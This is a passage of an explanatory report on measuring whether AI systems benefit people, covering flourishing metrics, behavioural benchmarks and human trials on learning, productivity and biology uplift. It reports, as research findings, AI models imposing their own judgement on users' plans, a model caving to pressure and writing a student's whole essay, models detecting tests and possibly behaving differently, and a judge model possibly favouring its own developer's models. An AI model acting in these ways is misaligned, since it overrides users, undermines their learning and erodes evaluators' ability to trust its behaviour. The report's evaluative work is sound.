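Ruan applies the test to the AI system together with the institution that uses it. In the preprint's example, two firms install identical AI agents, halve the working hours needed per unit of output and raise their profits. One dismisses staff quickly, monitors those who remain and passes most of the gains to shareholders. The other makes the change gradually, shares the profits and shortens the working week. The firms would rank about equally on conventional accounts, but the second ranks higher under Ruan's approach.

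This is an easy case, because the second firm does better on all seven dimensions that Ruan compares, and its only disadvantage is a higher initial cost. A firm that shortened the working week but also cut pay would test the method better.

### Flourishing metrics and scoring tables

To use Ruan's first condition, an evaluator has to measure value. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026), a companion preprint, proposes measuring six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Each measure combines people's own reports with other records. For relational well-being, an evaluator might ask people how lonely they are and count how many take part in community groups.

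The companion preprint then combines the six scores into a weighted average, F, with weights that add up to 1. It defines the "return on flourishing" as ΔF/C, the change in F divided by the resources spent.

On its own, the average would let a gain in one dimension hide a loss in another, which floors are meant to prevent. If a chatbot raised the emotional score of Ruth, the lonely widow, by 2 points and lowered her relational score by 1, F would still rise by 1/6 with equal weights. Ruan and colleagues therefore require that no dimension fall below an agreed threshold, that no group suffer an unacceptable loss, that the system do at least as well as feasible alternatives, and that the result hold up under other weights, measures and time periods. The last requirement is the most valuable addition to the three-part test, because it stops an evaluator from picking weights that give the answer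 she wants.

In an invented example, AI raises a company's output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, while workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. Under the rule, the company would have to redesign the rollout and test it again before extending it.

A geometric mean is a compromise between averaging the scores and requiring a minimum score on each dimension. Ruan and colleagues mention a benchmark of chatbot answers that uses one. If a system scores 90, 90 and 10 on three dimensions, the ordinary average is 63, but the geometric mean (the cube root of 90 × 90 × 10) is 43. A zero on any dimension makes the geometric mean zero.

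The return on flourishing has two weaknesses. It uses the change in F from one time to the next, so a system would get credit for improvements that were going to happen anyway. Ruan and colleagues ask for a comparison with what would have happened without the system, but their equation leaves it out. Because the return is a ratio, it also favours small projects. A system that costs £1 million and raises F by 2 points has a higher return than one that costs £8 million and raises it by 10, even if the organisation can afford the larger one and has no better use for the money. In their preprint, Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights or tried the framework in the field.

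The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, developed a simpler scheme with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. SCSP's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) is meant to help regulators decide which uses of AI deserve their attention. It pairs ten categories of harm with ten of benefit, such as privacy loss with privacy protection. Regulators can score each category from 1 to 5 on factors that include how acute the effect is, how many people it reaches, how long it lasts and how likely it is. For harms, they also consider how hard the harm is to detect and whether people can opt out. Regulators decide how to weight the scores.

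SCSP warns that its scores only rank effects, so a 4 is not exactly twice as much as a 2. But it also suggests averaging scores and comparing total harms with total benefits, and ranks don't support that arithmetic. Suppose system X scores 5 and 1 on two harms and system Y scores 3 and 4. X has the lower total, 6 against 7. But if "very high" harm is much worse than "high", the regulator could just as well label the top rank 10 instead of 5. The harms would stay in the same order, but X's total would rise to 11, and Y would then have the lower total.

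Some of the scoring instructions also lack a baseline. Under the tables in SCSP's appendix, a system that stores personal data securely gets the best score for privacy loss (1) and can also get the best score for privacy protection (5). The regulator would then count secure storage twice, the second time as a benefit, even though people would have had just as much privacy if the system had never collected their data. The scheme works better as a checklist for finding effects than as a way of adding them up.

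### Can the effects be compared at all?

Some philosophers deny that every pair of goods can be measured on a common scale. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes a way to recognise incommensurable goods. Suppose a council can fund either an AI system that helps preserve a dying language or one that shortens hospital waits, and cannot say which is better. If the two were equally valuable, shortening the waits by one more minute would make the hospital system better. But the council would probably still be unable to choose. In that case neither option is better and they are not equal either, so an evaluator has no total to calculate.

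A council with one budget still has to choose, and a switching value can help. If the language project costs £2 million more than its measurable benefits and the language has 5,000 speakers, the project is worth funding only if keeping the language is worth at least £400 per speaker. The Treasury recommends this calculation for benefits that nobody can express in money. Councillors may find it easier to judge whether keeping the language is worth that much than to name its value. Those who think a language has no price will reject this question too.

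Other critics accept a common scale but object that the weights are arbitrary. The formula behind decision-curve analysis goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it in 1884 to score tornado forecasts. The formula requires the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the profit from a true one. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that in most applications this ratio is unknown and impossible to measure.

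An evaluator doesn't always need to weigh effects against each other. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For example, if a hospital's old alarm gave 90 true alarms and 200 false ones, a new alarm that gave 95 true and 150 false on the same patients would be better, however much weight the evaluator gives to false alarms.

Where no option dominates, the evaluator can try a range of weights. The infection alarm beats both treating everyone and treating no one at any threshold between about 4 and 31 per cent. Doctors with thresholds of 5 and 30 per cent disagree widely about false alarms, but the alarm is the better choice for both. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) lists as an advantage of the method that researchers can apply it without first collecting data on costs and preferences.

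*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) used a wide range of thresholds, from 5 to 30 per cent. At 5 per cent, a missed cancer counts as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and at 30 per cent it counts as about 2.3 times as bad. Over most of that range, the study's model did better than referring everyone or no one.

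Somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable, and that choice can be contested as well, but people often find it easier to agree on a range than on a single number. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues exclude thresholds above 20 per cent, because they think no doctor or patient should require a higher risk of aggressive cancer before accepting a biopsy. If the verdict changes within the chosen range, the evaluator should report where it changes. The verdict on the energy adviser, for example, changes from beneficial to harmful once a pound lost by the poorer households counts for more than £2.40.

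The remaining objection is that people game targets. Once an organisation rewards a score, its staff have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest, and it becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to measure. Ruan and colleagues warn against using the return on flourishing as a ready-made goal for AI systems. But they also propose training objectives of the form R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit or another conventional target and F is flourishing, which they expect to become the dominant part. That would turn a measure of well-being into a training target, with the risk already noted for Ruth's chatbot.

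Even when nobody is deliberately gaming the measure, people can let a single number replace their judgement. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* found that decision-makers were still putting too much emphasis on benefit-cost ratios (benefits divided by costs). The Treasury responded by rejecting arbitrary cut-offs, and under its current guidance a project with a ratio below one can be worth funding if it has large benefits that nobody can price.

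Ruan and the Treasury both recommend reporting a profile, which lists effects separately by type and group, and treating any total as secondary. A profile can also mislead, because whoever compiles it chooses the rows, and because an indicator may be ambiguous. For example, more people using mental health services could mean that more people are ill or that more ill people are getting help. A profile also leaves the decision to the reader. But for the energy adviser, it needs only two lines: 800 households gain £60 each, and 200 poorer households lose £100 each. A councillor reading them might well suggest keeping the phone line open for the households that need it, an idea that neither +£28,000 nor −£1,200 would have prompted.

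## Tests of how models behave

In a behavioural benchmark, researchers give an AI model a fixed set of situations and score its responses. Most benchmarks measure capability, for example by counting correct answers to maths problems. Some newer ones measure whether a model treats its users in ways that should be good for them, such as helping a pupil to think instead of handing over the answer. Developers can run these tests before anyone uses the model, so the results provide the earliest evidence of whether it is beneficial. But the model's behaviour is only a proxy for what happens to the people who use it.

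### How ImpactBench works

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), led from the MIT Media Lab, combines criteria from 26 benchmarks into one test. Some criteria came from existing benchmarks and others from experts who answered an open call. The experts had to cite evidence that the behaviour they proposed to measure matters for people's lives.

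The first step was to turn these criteria into metrics, each describing one behaviour that an observer could see in a conversation, such as inviting the user to weigh up the options herself. A language model drafted the metrics and experts on the team revised them. The final set has 809 metrics. A model passes 460 of them by showing a desirable behaviour and the other 349 by avoiding a harmful one.

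A second language model then wrote three scenarios for each metric. In one, a learner wants the assistant to decide whether they should take a design course or a programming course. The team adapted every scenario for a teenager aged 13 to 17 and for an adult.

Next, a third model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user and talked with each tested model for up to six turns. It had private instructions to provoke a failure, partly by applying pressure at set moments. For instance, a simulated learner might say on turn three that enrolment is about to close. Otherwise, the simulated user responded to what the tested model wrote. The set moments kept the conversations comparable. Repeats of the same conversation differed 6.1 per cent of the time in which planned moves they covered, compared with 18.9 per cent without the set moments.

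Finally, a judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the transcript and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. In the example, a model that only compares the two courses does not pass, because it has not invited the learner to do any reasoning. The judge had no information about which metrics counted as desirable or harmful, and a program converted the judge's answers into passes and fails.

Three scenarios for two age groups on 809 metrics make 4,854 conversations for each model, and the team tested ten models, which makes 48,540.

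### What the ten models did

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. The results varied a good deal by subject.

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown (%) | Harmful behaviour avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 74.3 | 61.4 |
| – Privacy and security | 80.6 | 72.8 |
| – Physical health | 72.9 | 34.9 |
| Psychological | 68.8 | 44.6 |
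| – Learning and skill development | 45.9 | 16.3 |
| Social | 68.4 | 55.7 |

The figures for learning are the worst in the table, and they bear directly on Tegmark's hope that AI will amplify human intelligence. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay, "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations, a limit that protected academic honesty but not the student's learning.

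The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so these figures do not show how often models behave harmfully in ordinary conversations. The two sets of metrics also cover different behaviours, so the gap between 68.7 and 53.1 per cent does not show that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful. Comparisons between models are more informative. The ten models differed more on avoiding harm (30 to 68 per cent) than on desirable behaviour (59 to 75 per cent), so a school or clinic choosing between them would learn more from the scores for avoiding harm.

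Overall, the models avoided harmful behaviour slightly more often with teenagers than with adults, by 2.7 percentage points. On some metrics they did worse with teenagers. For example, they were 26.7 points less likely to suggest small steps for a teenager to try alone. But each metric has only 30 conversations per age group (three scenarios with ten models), so that gap amounts to eight conversations. Among 809 metrics, a few gaps of that size would probably arise by chance. The result is a good reason to run a larger test of that behaviour.

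The overall scores also depend on weighting. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues counted every conversation equally, which gave more influence to benchmarks with many metrics. Two of the 26 benchmarks, a Stanford list of chatbot harms and a child-safety benchmark called KORA, supply 183 of the 349 metrics on harm. When the team gave each benchmark equal weight, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth place at avoiding harm. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed first and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed last, so the top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the order of models with similar scores.

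### How far to trust the judge

Nineteen outside experts checked a sample of the conversations. Where several of them had rated the same conversation, the judge model agreed with the majority in 83.3 per cent of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the team also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often the experts and the judge each give a pass. Suppose experts would pass 90 out of 100 conversations. A judge that passed everything would agree with them 90 per cent of the time, but chance agreement would also be 90 per cent, so kappa would be 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. ImpactBench's kappa was 0.667, which implies chance agreement of 50 per cent: (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667. The judge's agreement with experts was therefore two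 thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

That is a respectable result, but several experts rated only 36 of the conversations, which covered four metrics and came from an earlier set of models. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 92 per cent.

The experts also disagreed with one another. One of the four metrics was whether a model "scaffolds" learning, meaning it supports a learner's reasoning without replacing it. On this metric, pairs of experts chose the same verdict (pass, borderline or fail) only 44.4 per cent of the time. A better judge model would not solve this problem, because the experts do not yet share a standard for it to match.

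Some of the judge's verdicts look suspicious. Seven metrics cover ways a model might impose its own judgement on a user's plans, and all ten models failed all seven in every conversation, 420 in total. Either every model has the same fault or the scoring instructions are wrong, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the instructions before attributing the failures to the models.

The judge may also have favoured its own company's models. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models tested, and it and GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model, took the top two places on both kinds of metric. That ranking may be accurate, but scoring the transcripts again with another company's model would help to rule out bias. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check in *HumanAgencyBench*, replacing their judge, OpenAI's o3, with three other models in turn, two of them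 from rival companies. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.914 (1 would mean an identical order).

### What different benchmarks reward

HumanAgencyBench measures how well models support human agency, which Sturgeon and colleagues define as people's capacity to shape their own future through action. It rewards six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Each has 500 test messages. The judge starts each response at 10 points and deducts some for each fault. In the learning tests, the user asks for guidance but not the answer, so a model loses 7 points for giving the answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions. When a student asked why a statistic in her regression kept falling, Claude 3 Haiku simply explained the reason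 and scored 0.

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which rewards accurate and helpful advice about seven parts of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith. Some of its 1,229 questions have correct answers. Others are open-ended, and models acting as judges score the replies on every relevant part of life. The total is the geometric mean of the seven scores, so one poor score pulls it down. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100.

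The seventh dimension, faith, is contestable. The benchmark builds on the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, but he treats religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main components. A model that scored 80 on the other six dimensions and 20 on faith would get a total of about 66. For someone who shares VanderWeele's view, the separate scores are more useful than the total.

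HumaneBench comes from the organisation Building Humane Technology. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a model puts the user's well-being first, even when instructed to disregard it. The criteria they adapted from the benchmark include suggesting breaks from a long conversation, encouraging contact with other people, and correcting users who believe they have an intimate relationship with the chatbot.

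These aims can conflict. In one of HumanAgencyBench's tests, a man believes he should never go more than five miles from his childhood home. He earns $60,000 a year in a job he finds dull, and has been offered his dream job, 1,200 miles away, for $110,000. If the assistant accepts his rule and advises him to turn the offer down, HumanAgencyBench rewards the reply for respecting his unusual value instead of steering him towards the money. Judging by its design, the Flourishing AI Benchmark would probably mark the reply down on finances and perhaps on meaning, though it might give some credit for staying close to family. HumaneBench's score would depend on whether the judge thought staying was good for him.

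The two benchmarks differ in the same way that theories of a good life do. HumanAgencyBench's test follows the man's own preferences, while the Flourishing AI Benchmark is closer to an objective list of what makes a life good. An evaluator who chooses a benchmark therefore also chooses a criterion of benefit, even if she doesn't intend to.

### Construct validity

A good score is evidence of benefit only if the test measures what its name suggests. Psychologists call this construct validity. A construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or support for agency. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent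 offered evidence that the test was valid, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

One example in the review is GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems that researchers use to test reasoning. Solving them also requires careful reading and arithmetic, so a wrong answer may have little to do with reasoning. Models also did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen the originals in training, so a right answer may not show reasoning either. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but they are more doubtful about using it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

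Benchmarks of human benefit have the same problem, and the constructs they try to measure are vaguer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Tests of the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should give different results (discriminant validity).

ImpactBench does well on the first check. It ranked the models on each benchmark and compared that ranking with the one from all the other benchmarks. For avoiding harm, the typical correlation was 0.80. But every benchmark used the same simulated user and the same judge, and any quirks in these would also make the results agree. ImpactBench does less well on the second check. The models' ranking on desirable behaviour had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on avoiding harm, so hundreds of metrics on subjects from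 privacy to creativity may largely be measuring one general quality. That quality could be real consideration for users or skill at producing replies that a judge model approves of. To tell these apart, researchers need evidence collected in another way, ideally from the people who use the models.

### From behaviour to outcomes

These tests are valuable mainly because they put every model in the same situations, so developers can compare a new version with the old one before releasing it. For instance, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on HumanAgencyBench's test of social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. It is debatable whether that change was good or bad for users, but a developer would want to know about it.

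The tests cannot show what happens to users afterwards. If Ruth's chatbot encourages her to ring her sister, it passes a metric on social connection. But Ruth benefits only if she rings or her life improves in some other way, and the test ends before anyone could find out. Six turns are also too few to show whether someone becomes dependent on a chatbot over months. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

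Finished products may also behave differently from the models that researchers test, because companies add their own instructions. Sturgeon and colleagues gave nine recent models a short instruction either to support the user's autonomy or to follow requests directly and efficiently. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.7 per cent with the first instruction and 35.5 per cent with the second.

Researchers have rarely tried to connect such scores to people's lives. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of how well AI systems meet ethical principles. Only a quarter of them assessed how users interact with a system's output, and the papers that proposed the measures contained little about how they relate to harms people experience.

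A randomised trial could test whether the benchmark scores predict how much people learn, and Sturgeon and colleagues suggest starting in education. On their learning tests, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 20 points higher with the autonomy instruction than with the direct one. Schools could build two versions of a maths tutor from that model, one with each instruction, and compare them in a trial like the earlier one, with an exam taken without the tutor. If pupils with the higher-scoring version did better on the exam, the benchmark would have predicted a difference in learning. If they did no better, the schools would have little reason to choose a tutor by its score.

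If marks have the standard deviation of 15 assumed earlier for the school tutor, the trial would need about 390 pupils per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 marks. Comparing two versions would show only whether the higher-scoring one is better. To learn how many exam marks a 10-point rise in the benchmark score is worth, researchers would have to compare several versions with different scores. They would need separate trials for outcomes such as loneliness. If the scores kept predicting trial results, developers could use the benchmark to screen new versions between trials. The trials would still need repeating from time to time, in case developers had begun to game the score.

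## Experiments on whether AI makes people more capable

Researchers have to test people to find out whether AI makes them more capable, because benchmarks test only the AI models. The result depends on which performances the researchers compare.

Uplift is the difference in performance between people with AI and comparable people without it. Synergy is the difference in performance between a person working with AI and whichever of the two does better alone. Retained skill is how well people perform once they no longer have the AI.

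uplift = person with AI − person alone

synergy = person with AI − max(person alone, AI alone)

Suppose Tom checks insurance claims for fraud and scores 70 out of 100. An AI system scores 80 on the same claims, and Tom scores 76 when he can see its advice. His uplift is 76 − 70 = +6, but the synergy is 76 − 80 = −4. The system's maker can truthfully advertise that it improves Tom's work, but his employer would catch more fraud by letting the system decide alone. The employer may still have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge.

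Neither figure shows what Tom has learned. His employer could test him without the system a year later. If he then scores 72, and similar colleagues who never had the system score 77, he has improved by 2 points, which is 5 fewer than he would have without the system.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, it expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, uplift was 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). If scores like Tom's had a standard deviation of 10 points, he would score about 6 points higher with the AI system than without it,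 but about 2 points lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people alone beat AI alone, the pair usually beat both, with an average synergy of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse on average than the AI alone, with a synergy of −0.54. One of the research teams used the same procedure on several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. At identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent.

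Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That judgement mattered because a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its advice, made no significant difference.

These experiments are now dated. Most asked people to choose among fixed options, and few involved chatbots. If the pattern still holds, stronger models will make synergy rarer for such decisions, because people working with AI will find it harder to outperform the AI alone. Dividing the work better between people and AI might help. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average synergy in those three was positive (0.22), but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

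Later reviews, which cover newer models, look at learning instead of synergy. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies using ChatGPT-3.5 and studies using the stronger ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the coursework rarely needed the extra ability. Microsoft (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that a general chatbot told to act as a teacher cannot do everything good teaching requires, but was more hopeful about experimental tutors that build in proven teaching methods.

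### Learning mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of two AI tutors with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the trial took place in autumn 2023, in about fifty classes across three year groups. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. PNAS published the study in 2025.

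In each session, pupils first did practice problems on material they had already studied, then took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned what pupils could use during practice. One group had only notes and a textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and drew on advice from teachers. Both tutors ran on GPT-4.

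During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI. These percentages are relative, so if pupils without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 in both parts, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam.

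GPT Tutor largely removed the harm, but Bastani and colleagues report in their preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, that pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those with only a textbook, despite doing far better during practice. They also report that many pupils used GPT Base to copy solutions and didn't notice that they had learned less. A school that relied on practice grades or pupils' opinions would therefore have misjudged GPT Base.

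A British trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), had a more encouraging result. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools in May and June 2025. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform provided either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor worked alone, and in others LearnLM drafted each message for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace. The kind of help each pupil received was assigned at random.

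| Share of pupils' answers or topics (%) | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| At least one later question on the topic right | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question on the next topic right | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

The last row is the closest measure of retained skill, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM's lead of 10 points over written hints is almost certainly real. Its lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is less certain, with a plausible range from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The trial did not test whether pupils still knew the mathematics months later.

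The supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often to adjust the pace, because pupils lost patience when it kept asking questions after they had found the answer. The trial therefore shows what an expert tutor can do with AI. No pupils used LearnLM on its own, so the trial cannot show whether the tutor and LearnLM did better together than either would have alone, or whether a school could use LearnLM without a supervisor.

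*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two newer studies with opposite results. Contractor and Reyes gave an AI assistant to some of their 211 participants and found that it raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 people, found that AI assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 marks, those effects would be a gain of about 4 marks and a loss of about 6.

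How people used the assistant may explain the difference. The gains in the first trial went mainly to people who asked for explanations, and the losses in the second fell mainly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But people chose what to ask, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place. Bastani and colleagues have better evidence because they chose at random which pupils got the tutor that withheld answers.

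### Learning to program

The same problem arises at work, where people often have to learn something new under pressure to finish. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone could search the web during the tasks and took a quiz on Trio afterwards without AI.

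The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, it is a large loss for so short an exercise, and one that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

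Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had it, and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing this. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which fits that explanation.

They also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those with AI by how they had used it.

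| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |

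The table suggests that people can use AI without giving up learning. But apart from the two people who scored 86 per cent, even the more engaged users did no better than programmers without AI. The groups are tiny and self-selected, so the table is more useful for planning the next trial than for advising programmers. That trial could assign some people to an assistant that only explains concepts and others to one that writes code.

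### Experienced programmers and the speed they felt

People who already have a skill usually first want to know how much time an AI tool will save them. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task. Those with AI finished about 21 per cent faster, although the uncertainty was large.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 developers in their study brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude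 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI. Before they started, they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

The slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, and it applies to people who knew their code unusually well. The gap between felt and measured speed matters more for judging AI systems in general, because these experts had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped them at all. Self-reported time savings, including those that governments cite for their own staff, need to be checked against measured times.

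In August 2025 METR began a second trial of newer tools with 10 of the original developers and 47 new recruits. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original developers 18 per cent less time with AI (range 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new recruits 4 per cent less (range 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

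The experiment ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged them. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

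For example, a developer might have ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each, so she needs 62 hours instead of 100, a saving of 38 per cent. If she submits only the six jobs that AI barely speeds up, the trial will show a saving of just 10 per cent.

METR also found it hard to measure time when developers worked on something else while an AI agent finished a task. It is considering shorter trials with better pay, tasks that developers cannot choose, and designs in which each person works either with AI throughout or without it. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably make even more people refuse to join. Based on its interviews, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. That is plausible, but the trial is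 only weak evidence of how much.

### Uplift that nobody should want

Making people more capable could also be dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus from its genetic sequence. These skills are useful to medical researchers, but also to anyone who wants to start an epidemic.

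The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks, including keeping human cells alive and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes. Seventy-six were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5, all without the usual safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests).

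Only 5.2 per cent of people with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it completed the three central tasks. At growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

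The main result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

If AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at laboratory work, a college that trains laboratory technicians would be pleased, but an official who works to prevent biological attacks would be alarmed. The change in probability is the same in both cases, but the expected net benefit differs because a student's success is beneficial and an attacker's is enormously harmful.

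Before paying for AI, the college should also consider the low end of the uncertainty range, 0.74, at which AI gets in the students' way, while the official should consider the high end, 2.62. Neither should take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case, because newer models and better tools could help beginners more.

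People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, those with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Unlike METR's developers, the people using AI had frequent and obvious failures to learn from, such as cells dying in the dish.

### The calculator argument

Bastani's pupils and Shen and Tamkin's programmers did worse once they had to work without AI. It is debatable whether that is a harm if they will always have the tool. Few adults mind being unable to work out a square root by hand, because a calculator is quicker and gets it right. Engelbart, who treated a person and their tools as one system, could say that an exam without AI tests only part of that system. Shen and Tamkin mention that accounting software freed professionals from calculation to look for better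 bookkeeping and tax strategies. If AI does the same for programmers, it may not matter much if they forget how Trio works.

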